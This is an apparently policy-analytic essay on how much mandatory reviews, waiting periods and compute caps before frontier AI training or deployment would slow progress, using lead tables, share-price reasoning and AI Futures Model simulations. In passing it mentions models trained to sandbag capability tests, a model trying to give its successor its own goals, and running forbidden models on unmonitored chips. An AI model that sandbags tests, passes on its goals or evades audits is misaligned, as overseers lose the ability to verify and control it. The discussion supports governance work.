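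The table shows the share of its lead that a developer would lose if its rival kept working at full speed. Four weeks is the middle estimate for one review. The longer delays, 17 weeks with catch-up and 24 weeks without, are the lags after four generations with six-week reviews and no slack, where each run waits for the previous model.

| Total delay | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
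|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 17 weeks | 131% | 65% | 33% |
| 24 weeks | 185% | 92% | 46% |

A figure above 100% means that the rival has overtaken the developer. One review would not let a rival overtake a company with a three-month lead, but a few in a row could. Even four of the slower reviews would leave a small lead over China at the low end of Amodei's range, and more than half of the original lead at the high end.

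A lead of a given length also represents more capability when progress is faster. At the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic, six weeks bring about as much progress as 12 weeks did a year earlier. Older estimates of the tolerable delay may therefore be too long.

The competitor may also lose time for its own reasons. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that OpenAI's safety problems in the autumn had already slowed it by about as much as Anthropic now plans to wait. This is a guess, since nobody has published how far the pauses set OpenAI back. If it is correct, Anthropic's delay would cancel out the time it had just gained on OpenAI.

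### Is computing power a better measure than the lead?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down frontier AI research without losing too much power. Parrack defines "pacing" as running this research below its maximum speed while continuing to use AI. One way to do this would be to cap the computing power that companies use for research. The essay assumes that pacing is good for safety and considers its effect on American power.

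Parrack's main claim is that computing power gives the United States a more important advantage over China than its few months' lead in research. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If both companies started from equally capable models, the American company's research would be about 1.9 times as fast. The advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing power because researchers cannot divide their work perfectly among more chips.

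On these figures, a company would regain its lead fairly quickly. If an American company stands still for six weeks while its Chinese counterpart makes six weeks of progress, the American company needs just under seven weeks after restarting to restore its old lead, because it gains 0.9 weeks on its rival each week. It would still be behind where it would have been without the delay.

Computing power also matters for using AI. In an example from Parrack, China has one unit of computing power in total and the United States has nine. If each uses half a unit for research, China has half a unit left to run AI workers in its economy and armed forces, while the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. But the example treats American research as one effort. If several American companies each matched China's total, the country would have less left over.

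Parrack also doubts that a slower pace would add much delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a company that worked more carefully might have avoided some of them. The pauses above give this some support, because OpenAI lost a whole training run in September after its August repairs failed to close a gap in its network controls. But a review would prevent such a loss only if the reviewers found the fault, and nobody knows whether they would have found that one.

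A slower pace would also give companies more time to protect their work from spies. If China can steal model weights or copy research secrets, it can erase much of the American lead overnight, however fast American companies train. Anthropic gives this as one reason for its own delay.

The essay takes up three ways in which the argument from computing power could fail:

- **China might pool its computing power while the United States cannot.** Competing companies share the American total. If four of them divided nine units equally, each would have 2.25 units against one unit in a single Chinese project. Each would still be ahead, but by less than the 3.5 times in Parrack's comparison.
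- **Export controls might fail.** The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China. If China could buy or make many more of them, the nine-to-one advantage would shrink while American companies were holding back.
- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** Nobody can measure the lead exactly, and a country that believes it is nine months ahead could be only three months ahead.

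The risk that export controls fail is a weak objection to a delay of a few weeks. Large data centers usually take more than a year to build, so China could not close a nine-to-one gap between November and January. The objection is stronger against a slowdown lasting years.

The more serious worry is that repeated reviews could accidentally lose the lead. Parrack's estimate of 1.9 times faster research holds only when both sides have equally good models. As AI does more of the research, a country with a better model could work faster even with fewer chips. If American companies fell far enough behind, their extra computing power might no longer make up for it. A government could reduce this risk by regularly measuring the lead and shortening the reviews if it became too small.

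The argument also provides little reassurance for a single company. American computing power may give Anthropic an advantage over Chinese competitors, but OpenAI has access to it too.

### One company's delay and a rule for all

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if they cooperated, but each has a reason not to, whatever the other does. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but a developer that slows down alone risks losing to the others. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that no company can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". They asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow development.

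Suppose company A is nine weeks ahead of company B, its closest American rival, and 30 weeks ahead of the best Chinese developer. A six-week delay has the following effects:

| Who waits six weeks | A's lead over B | A's lead over the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Only A | 3 weeks | 24 weeks |
| A and B | 9 weeks | 24 weeks |
| All three | 9 weeks | 30 weeks |

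An American law would keep A from losing ground to B, but both would still lose six weeks to China. Only an agreement with China would prevent that loss. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate such an agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Under a common rule, each company would still pay for idle chips and wait longer for its new revenue. But it would permanently lose fewer sales, because customers could not switch to a new American model that had not been reviewed. Investors' losses might be more widespread if every company slowed at once. Axios estimates that around 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

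The same rule would delay some companies more than others. If company A has a finished cluster and company B is still waiting for electricity, a six-week review delays A by six weeks without delaying B. A rule that covers only models more capable than any before would also delay the leader first, and a company close behind might release a similar model without a review. If a single team handles all the reviews, their order could decide which company takes the lead.

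Companies would also have to trust that their rivals were waiting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions by each company. Anthropic has also called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate. An outside board that approved each generation could provide part of this, because it would know when every company had permission to start.

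### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, which suggests that investors did not expect it to hurt the company badly.

If the delay pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks without reducing them, and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less. Losing customers to competitors would make the fall larger. The actual change was a rise about 14 times as large as the 1.1% fall, so most of it must have had other causes.

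Many things could have caused the rise in Anthropic's shares. The same essay announced the 14-day trial, the pause on releases and a plan for federal legislation. Some investors may have expected a law to slow Anthropic's competitors too, or may have thought that better security would prevent an expensive accident. Altman and Brockman published their own essay in favor of limits later the same day. The shares were up only about 8% in early trading, so roughly half of the rise came after that.

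The shares also moved a great deal without such news. They had been on the market only 11 days. In the week before the announcement they dipped below their initial price of $83, then recovered to almost $92 by the last close before Amodei's essay, a gain of more than 10%.

Economists usually handle this problem by comparing a share's price change with those of the market and similar companies on the same day. They also need a price history to know how much the share normally moves, and Anthropic had almost none. Several delays by different listed companies, announced on days without other important news, would be much better evidence of what investors think a few weeks are worth.

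## How much do simulations say such delays slow AI progress?

In published simulations, starting one pretraining run six weeks late delays AI progress by two or three days. Keeping every new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days delays progress by two to five months. These results all come from one forecasting program, so they share its assumptions. Nobody can yet check the results against real events.

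### How the simulation works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. Four of them matter here:

- Automated Coder: AI does all of the programming.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI is as good at AI research as the best people, so it can do all of that research.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI can do nearly all white-collar work.
- Superintelligence: AI is much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks.

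The forecast starts from a company's computing power for training and experiments, its researchers, and the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It also takes into account AI's research judgment, meaning how well it chooses which experiments to run, and how quickly that judgment improves. Research speeds up as AI takes over more of the coding and then more of the judgment.

Nobody knows the right value for most of these inputs, so the AI Futures Project gives each one a range and runs the program many times with different values. Half the runs show a longer delay than the median, and half show a shorter one.

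The effect of a rule is the difference between a milestone's date with the rule and without it. During a new model's waiting period, the company has to use the best model that has already completed its own wait to help with research. A pretraining delay lets researchers keep using their newest model but holds back a large block of training.

### The results

Lifland published the AI Futures Project's figures the day after Amodei's essay. Gould and Bostock separately ran the latest version of the project's simulation and measured the delay to superintelligence.

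| Delay | Milestone | How much later it arrives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late, research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
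| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. His figures for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions he calls generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably cause less delay.

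The AI Futures Project has also simulated its proposed nine-month rule. It found that at low levels of capability, the rule allows faster progress than requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, but at high levels it allows slower progress. If the pattern in Gould and Bostock's two runs continued, a nine-month wait would delay superintelligence by more than a year. That estimate is weak because it relies on only two runs, and nine months is more than four times the longest wait in them.

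Limits on computing power can slow progress more than a wait of two or three months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that letting companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast AI-driven progress, by a year. In their example, a company uses 64% for this purpose before the cap.

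### Why a six-week delay costs less than a 14-day wait

The pretraining delay is three times as long as the 14-day wait but has a much smaller effect in the simulation, because it happens only once and research continues during it. The 14-day wait applies to every new model, and each time researchers have to work without their best tool.

In the standard form of the AI Futures Model, capability depends on all the computation a company has ever used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of its software. A late pretraining run leaves that total lower than it would have been, but the shortfall matters less as the total grows.

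A simplified calculation shows how quickly a company can recover from a delay. Suppose that each year total training compute quadruples and software becomes three times as efficient, as Epoch AI estimates for algorithms. If all training stops for six weeks, the total ends up 15% lower than it would have been, but a year after the delay began the gap is only about 4%. Capability grows twelvefold a year on these assumptions, so the company needs about six and a half days to make up the difference.

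The setback depends heavily on when the milestone is due. If a milestone were due on the day the delay ended, the same six-week delay would postpone it by more than three weeks.

Lifland's figure of two to three days is lower than six and a half, but it is plausible because post-training and experiments continue during a pretraining delay, and software may now be improving faster than Epoch AI's estimate. His figure may still be too low because the formula applies every new algorithm to all past training, as if old models improved by themselves. In practice, a developer has to train a new model to get the full benefit of better algorithms, and a pretraining delay postpones that training run.

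The next model would still be weeks late. The simulation measures the delay to dangerous capabilities, which may come from a later model. By then, the company has recovered most of the lost time.

A waiting period works differently because the company never gets to stop waiting. Researchers always use AI that is somewhat out of date. If the help they get from AI doubles every *D* days, and research speed rises in proportion, a wait of *W* days reduces the speed of research by this share:

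1 − 2^(−*W*/*D*)

If AI's help with research doubles every six months, a 14-day wait makes research 5% slower, and the company loses about 19 days of research over a year. A 60-day wait makes it 20% slower, a loss of about 74 days. These figures leave out that slower research also delays the next improvement in the AI that does the research.

If the help instead doubles every two months, the 14-day wait slows research by 15% and the 60-day wait slows it by half. A 60-day-old model is much further behind the newest one when progress is fast. This explains why the same 14-day wait delays full automation of AI research by two weeks but superintelligence by more than five weeks. It also fits the views of elifland and romeo, who expect a cap on computing power to slow progress immediately and see more long-term benefits in waiting periods. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two.

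### Which results apply to a sign-off

The six-week result is the closest evidence on approval before pretraining, but it covers only one delay. A sign-off rule could delay every generation, and an estimate of two to three days would then be far too low.

As a rough estimate from the simplified calculation, stopping training for six out of every 26 weeks would keep the total about 23% below its normal path, a lag of about five and a half weeks of progress. The lag would not keep growing, because the calculation treats the runs as independent. Five and a half weeks is probably too high, since the same method gives more than twice Lifland's figure for a single delay. Any slack before pretraining would reduce the lag further.

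For approval before internal deployment, the waiting-period runs are the better guide. Gould and Bostock's two results suggest the following delays to superintelligence for the three estimates of how long a review takes:

- One-week review: about three weeks
- Four-week review: about nine weeks
- 13-week review: about six months

Only the four-week figure lies between simulated waits. The other two are extrapolations, and all three assume that reviewers take the same time over every model.

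A once-per-generation sign-off could cause less delay than these figures indicate, because the simulated wait applies to each new model, while a sign-off might not apply to updates. If reviewers approved a new model in March and its developer released updates in May and July that needed no approval, researchers could use those updates at once. They would have to wait only while reviewers studied the next generation, and testing checkpoints during training would shorten that wait.

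If updates bring most of the progress, the rule would cause little delay because it would miss most of the improvements it was meant to control. annawang would cover a whole model family as soon as any version of it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, whether that version comes from pretraining or a later stage. This rule would catch large updates, and the simulated delays would fit it better.

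### How reliable is the simulation?

Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide distributions, so a median delay of two months could include many runs with much shorter delays and others with much longer ones. The delays vary partly because a waiting period has more effect when AI speeds up research quickly. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since it thinks fast progress is more dangerous. The median therefore understates how much the rule would slow progress in the cases that worry the project most.

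The project has also revised its forecasts by far more than any delay in the table. Its December 2025 update put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

A forecast that puts a milestone a year too early both with and without a waiting period can still estimate the delay correctly, because the delay is the difference between the two dates. But a mistake about how much AI speeds up research affects that difference directly, because the waiting period takes away that help.

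METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from this help. If Tadepalli's lower estimate is right, a waiting period would probably slow research less than it does in the simulation. He concludes that the evidence favors rules limiting computing power for research.

Computing power for experiments is also an important input to the AI Futures Model. The project polled AI researchers to estimate how much research would slow down with less of it. Their answers are informed guesses, because no leading company has tested the effect of cutting its computing power by 90%.

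The forecasting model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a very different answer. It predicts AI's "time horizon", a measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In this model, better algorithms come from experiments whose only input is computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

On these assumptions, a waiting period would cause no delay because it leaves computing power unchanged. The paper says its assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. A delay of zero is hard to reconcile with the evidence from 2026, because even Tadepalli accepts that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Still, the true delay could be well below the AI Futures Project's median.

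People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept a waiting period more easily, because if they are right, the rule would slow AI progress very little. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for its nine-month proposal.

Gould and Bostock's results aren't an independent check on Lifland's, because both used the same forecasting model. Gould and Bostock found longer delays for the same 14-day wait, but they also measured a later milestone. The agreement shows that two teams can get consistent answers from one model, which is much weaker evidence than agreement between two different models.

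Anthropic's 14-day trial is unlikely to settle the question either. If the wait slows research by about 5%, the effect would be far too small to show up in estimates as uncertain as METR's. A longer wait would be easier to study, especially if the company recorded which projects its researchers put off and how much work they did with the older model.

### Slower progress and a company's losses

The simulations estimate when capabilities arrive, which is a poor measure of what a delay costs one company. A six-week pretraining delay may barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive, but it can postpone a company's sales by several weeks.

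A waiting period can allow a company to sell a new model from the first day but require its own researchers to continue with an older one. The company then loses no sales of the new model, but slower research delays later models. The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month rule to put models in public use before companies use them for AI research, which it thinks would give society more time to respond.

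If only one company follows the rule, the milestone may also arrive sooner than the simulation suggests. Suppose the company is three months ahead and a waiting period sets it back by four. A competitor then gets there first, so the milestone is delayed by three months instead of four.

An approval rule for all American companies might slow Chinese developers too. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models and algorithms to copy or steal. The size of the effect depends on how much Chinese companies now rely on American work.

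### Do short delays buy enough time?

Critics of Amodei's plan argue that a delay short enough for companies to accept is too short to make AI much safer. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in Gould and Bostock). The simulated 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide the time he wanted, whether or not that much time would be enough.

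Others want AI development slowed much more. Larsen and Dean think even the one-year delay from their cap probably wouldn't be enough, and they would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He at first understood Amodei's September essay as proposing to slow to about 50 km/h. After seeing the 14-day wait, he wrote that 85 would have been more accurate, and he wants to stop the car.

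A delay can also come at the wrong time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that safety work is especially valuable during certain critical windows, but that nobody knows exactly when they will open. A pause that ends before a window opens may fail to lengthen it, or may even shorten it. The essay argues for limits that a government can tighten or loosen as it learns more, such as a rising cap or a tax with a variable rate.

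The simulated pretraining delay has this problem because the company recovers most of the lost time before dangerous capabilities arrive. Waiting periods do better because their effect grows as AI takes over more research. But the AI Futures Project thinks that even under the nine-month rule, too much of the extra time would come at relatively low levels of capability. It wants more of that time to come later, when the risks are greater and AI could help with safety research.

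What people do during a delay may matter more than its length. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a company dividing its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. In the model, if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research reduces that chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same move reduces it to 14%.

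The best rule that Gan tested also takes computing power from capability research, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point. This is evidence that a modest slowdown adds little once a company has greatly increased its safety research. It is much weaker evidence about long slowdowns, because the regulator in Gan's model limits how long any capability can be delayed. The starting probabilities are also assumptions.

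Defenders of a sign-off can accept most of these criticisms. They see a review as a way to find out whether a model is safe enough to use and to stop it if it is not. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches a model trying to give its successor its own goals. Slowing down would probably help, but the project would want the company to withdraw the model and wait until it had good protections.

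The delays in the table don't include refusals. Suppose reviewers spend four weeks on each of six models and bar the company from using one of them for half a year. The reviews take 24 weeks in total and the refusal lasts 26, so a forecast that counts only the reviews would miss more than half of the waiting time, and probably the part that improved safety most.

Amodei would let an agency substantially lengthen a fixed waiting period, which he calls "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock), after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day trial as practice for longer waits.

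These replies weaken both the objection that a sign-off provides too little time and the claim that it delays progress very little. If a board approved every model after four weeks, the delay would be fairly predictable, but the board would stop nothing. Refusing dangerous models could prevent a disaster, but the refusals might last for months, and no simulation can predict how many there will be.

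## What if generations shrink to weeks or training never stops?

Approval once per generation causes little delay only if generations are long and easy to tell apart. A six-week review that adds its full length to each generation cuts a developer's pace to 81% of normal if generations otherwise come 26 weeks apart, but to 50% if they come every six weeks. If training never stops, there are no separate generations to approve, so a rule needs some other event to trigger a review.

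### The effect of shorter intervals

The table applies the formula *T* / (*T* + *d*), which is for a developer whose runs each have to wait for the previous model. The last column shows the longest added delay that would keep the pace at 90%, which is always a ninth of the interval.

| Normal interval between generations | Pace with a 4-week delay | Pace with a 6-week delay | Longest delay for a 90% pace |
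|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 87% | 81% | 20 days |
| 12 weeks | 75% | 67% | 9 days |
| 6 weeks | 60% | 50% | 5 days |
| 2 weeks | 33% | 25% | Less than 2 days |

These are worst-case figures because they leave out catch-up and any research done with older models. But a fixed-length review takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle. Even a developer that could build a model overnight would complete at most eight or nine generations a year if each needed a six-week review.

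The interval between generations can shrink because AI is advancing faster or because a developer divides the same progress into smaller steps. Smaller steps leave reviewers less new material to examine each time, so they may finish sooner. But if AI is advancing faster, each generation may differ from the last as much as before and take just as long to review.

Reviewers could also run out of time. The European Union's code of practice recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, as miclchen notes, so one team working without a break could complete 13 reviews a year. Three developers that each produced a generation every 12 weeks would need all 13, leaving the team no time to clear a backlog.

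### Will intervals get shorter?

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson put the gap between frontier models at one to two years and the length of a training run at about three months. The two OpenAI models tied to new large runs in 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, came out 19 weeks apart. That is only one interval, but with a 19-week cycle, a six-week review would cut the pace to 76% of what it would otherwise be. Progress may also be speeding up. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

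Davidson asks whether long training runs would hold back a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. He starts from the point at which AI does all AI research, and asks how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. His rough answer is five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

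That answer leaves out training. Once he adds it as a separate step, the overall pace doubles only when research and training both take half as long. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the research time. A sixth halves the training time, because the developer can use it to train an equally capable model with half the computation instead of training a better one. It therefore takes six doublings instead of five to double the pace of progress, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, training raises the number to two.

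Davidson's simple simulation gives a much larger effect. It assumes that a training run still takes 100 days when AI takes over the research, and that algorithms then double in efficiency every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Capability in the simulation goes to infinity, which represents reaching some real limit, in about five months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days instead of 100, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it.

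The two results differ because the simulation starts with long runs, while the simpler analysis assumes that developers have been shortening them for years. Forethought presents the work as a rough research note. The note assumes that developers can finish training sooner by dividing it among enough chips. If they can't, long runs would slow progress much more.

Better algorithms can shorten a training run but not a review. Suppose a generation takes 26 weeks of development plus a six-week review, and development then becomes eight times as fast. Development now takes just over three weeks per generation, but the review still takes six, so new generations arrive only about three and a half times as often.

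The largest training runs have grown longer over the years, which means developers have so far used better algorithms to make models more capable rather than to shorten runs. OpenAI probably achieved the 19-week gap by overlapping two generations.

Physical limits could also keep generations apart. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects that investors, unsure of their returns, will fund one expansion, see how much the resulting products earn and then decide on the next. Larger clusters also take longer to build, so there would be long gaps between training runs that each need far more chips than the last.

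But construction limits the size of runs more than their number. A cluster that can complete one 100-day run can complete two 50-day runs in the same time. If better algorithms make each short run as productive as the long one used to be, generations come twice as often without new construction. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats computing power as the only input to better algorithms. If that is right, faster AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress, and generations would not shorten in this way.

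### Progress between pretraining runs

Developers rarely publish how much of a new model's improvement comes from pretraining and how much from later stages. The evidence from 2026 is indirect, but it suggests that the later stages matter a great deal:

- OpenAI and Anthropic released numbered versions every eight to ten weeks, about twice as often as OpenAI's two known pretraining runs led to a release.
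- The US government held back GPT-5.6 Sol for a review, although OpenAI has not publicly tied that model to a new pretraining run. A rule that counted only new pretraining runs could have missed a model that officials considered worth stopping.
- The training run that OpenAI put on hold in the summer was its largest planned reinforcement learning run, so post-training now has large runs of its own.

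Some improvements need little or no training. Forethought lists better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper ways of running a model, and thinks such gains could allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch. A developer could therefore make a lot of progress between approvals if they were required only for new pretraining runs.

### When training never stops

Under continuous training, a developer keeps training one model instead of starting again with a new one, and periodically releases a saved checkpoint to staff or customers. June's checkpoint may be far more capable than January's, but there is no particular day when one model ended and another began.

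In Davidson's simulation, a company spends half of its training chips on finding better algorithms and the other half on training the same AI further. The simulation counts "effective" computation, in which each later day of training is worth more because the algorithms have improved. According to its table, the total is 1.6 times the original after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion.

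If approval were required only for a new pretraining run, the company would need it once, before the original run, and not during the 200 days in which its AI became 13 times as productive.

### Three possible triggers

Lawmakers could instead require approval each time the total computation used to train a model doubles. Auditors can check that total fairly easily from the number of chips and the hours they ran. A developer whose total quadruples every year would need two approvals a year. If the rule applied only at each tenfold increase, the same developer would need one about every 20 months. But computation is a poor measure of capability when algorithms improve quickly, because a developer could make its model much better without coming near the next threshold.

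A capability threshold would catch those gains. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests that developers can't prepare for. A model would need approval once it scored a set amount above the last approved one.

A developer might respond by training its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. The auditors could give the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden abilities, and have AI systems search the company's research for signs that anyone had trained the model to underperform.

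The strictest rule would require approval for every checkpoint. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a generation, but the number of reviews would depend on how often the developer saved the model. The table assumes one developer, training computation that quadruples each year and four weeks per review.

| What requires approval | Reviews a year | Reviews a year if capabilities advance twice as fast | Reviewing time |
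|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling of total training computation | 2 | 2 | 8 weeks |
| Each capability gain that used to take 26 weeks | 2 | 4 | 8 weeks, rising to 16 |
| Every checkpoint, saved weekly | 52 | 52 | 208 weeks |

Reviewing every weekly checkpoint from a single developer would keep four teams busy all year. The capability threshold is the only one of the three that leads to more reviews when progress speeds up. That makes it better for safety, but the total delay also grows when each lost week sets the developer back the most.

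Amodei's proposed waiting period has a capability trigger that excludes small gains. Anthropic's 14-day trial covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the passage in Häggström. On a plain reading, that includes small advances, but the wording doesn't specify whose frontier counts. If it is the whole industry's, a model that beat every earlier Claude but not OpenAI's best would be exempt.

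Other rules don't require defining a generation. Under one that elifland and romeo describe, a company could do AI research with any model no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier. Staff could use a new, smaller model immediately if it met that limit. Larsen and Dean suggest enforcing their cap on computing power by having companies publish audited figures every two weeks. Auditors would check how the companies used their chips, so they wouldn't need to judge whether any model is safe.

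### annawang's rule for checkpoints

In November 2026, annawang proposed a rule that combines a capability trigger with a wait for every checkpoint. It requires a period of safety testing but no approval, so it is closer to Amodei's waiting period than to a sign-off.

The rule covers a model family once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer can't avoid it through small updates. Suppose "substantially" means ten points on an index, and each update adds three. The fourth update is then 12 points better than the last model that waited, so the rule applies.

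The developer makes the initial claim about whether a family is covered, and faces a penalty if that claim turns out to be wrong. annawang has not settled the size of the penalty. A minimum capability level exempts developers of weak and harmless models.

For a covered family, the wait of 10 to 90 days starts when the developer registers a checkpoint by sending its hash to an auditor. Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the developer can't pass off a newer version as the registered one. Training can continue during the wait because the rule does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use.

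With weekly registration and a 10-day wait, the best version available to staff for general work is always between 10 and 17 days old. With a 90-day wait, it is between 90 and 97 days old.

The loss depends on how quickly AI improves, not on the number of generations. If the help that researchers get from AI doubles every six months, a 10-day wait slows research by about 4% and a 90-day wait by about 29%. This holds whether the developer trains continuously or in separate runs, so such a wait is much easier to apply to continuous training than approval once per generation is.

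In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early. annawang gives the example of a developer whose model is already causing damage and who has just trained a corrected model that could counter it. The developer could use the new model only to respond to that incident, and a standards body would have to confirm or withdraw the permission within a set time.

annawang considered a stricter rule that would also stop the developer from training the next checkpoint during the wait, and rejected it for two reasons. One is that developers would take fewer checkpoints out for testing. A developer that registered a checkpoint every week and then had to stop for 10 days would train only 41% of the time. If it registered one every 26 weeks, it would train 95% of the time. The stricter rule would therefore reward developers for showing their models to testers as rarely as possible.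 When training can continue, frequent registration helps the developer, because staff get newer versions.

The other reason is the algorithmic overhang that a block on training creates. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training computation leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody gets around it, and progress can then return largely to where it would have been. When approval is required before pretraining, the limit always ends suddenly, on the day the board approves. How much the developer then catches up depends on whether its research continued during the review.

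The proposal still leaves much of the work to the developer. With weekly registration and a 90-day wait, about 13 checkpoints would be waiting at once, and the developer might test only the few it wanted to use. Registration proves which version the developer had, but not how the developer used it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors can't verify a delay to internal deployment without checking how the developer uses its computing power, because it could run the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors. The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would help by recording, for each internal use of a model, which model ran, when, and which AI research jobs it started.

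### Saving up improvements for one large step

Any review that adds a fixed delay encourages fewer and larger steps, even if it doesn't block training. With a six-week review and no slack, a developer that moves from a six-week interval to a 26-week one raises its pace from 50% to 81% of what it would be without review. It would have to combine more than four small generations into one.

Waiting also costs something, because improvements earn nothing while the developer holds them back. Shops face the same choice when they decide how much stock to order at once, and the standard formula for that problem works here too. Let *c* be the cost of one review and *h* the cost of holding back one week's worth of improvements for a week. The cheapest interval, in weeks, is

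√(2*c*/*h*)

If *c* is 18 times *h*, the developer does best with a step every six weeks. If the review becomes four times as expensive, the best interval doubles to 12 weeks, and each step contains twice as many improvements. The formula assumes steady progress and ignores competitors. A developer in a close race would lose more by holding improvements back, so it would put fewer in each step.

Software engineers have long faced this problem. In *Small Batches Still Matter When Agents Write The Code*, Anastasov favors releasing small changes because people can understand each one and reverse it quickly if something breaks. He describes a team that tries to limit each change to 500 lines but keeps failing because AI agents go on writing until the whole feature looks finished. In *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), a QCon San Francisco talk, two Netflix employees explain that when a company stops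 all releases, security fixes can be held up with everything else, and the waiting changes can all arrive together when the freeze ends.

The comparison with AI models is imperfect because a developer usually can't remove one part of a model's training and leave the rest, as an engineer often can with a faulty change to a program. The developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint, and may be reluctant to if that means giving up half a year of improvements. Larger steps also make the reviewers' work harder, since tests designed for the last approved model are less likely to suit a much more capable one.

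annawang's rule gives developers little reason to save up improvements, because several waits can run at the same time and a small step doesn't hold up the next one. A sign-off rule could reduce the incentive by making reviews shorter for smaller steps. If a review always took one-sixth as long as the work it covered, the pace would be 86% at every interval, and a developer would gain nothing by combining steps. A six-week generation would then get a one-week review, and a two-week generation would get just over two days.

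That would be hard to achieve if more capable models need longer tests, as annawang expects. Reviewers could use AI to work faster, but only if they had good reason to trust its assessments. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. Observing how a model behaves during a two-week task takes at least two weeks, even if the developer trained the model in less.
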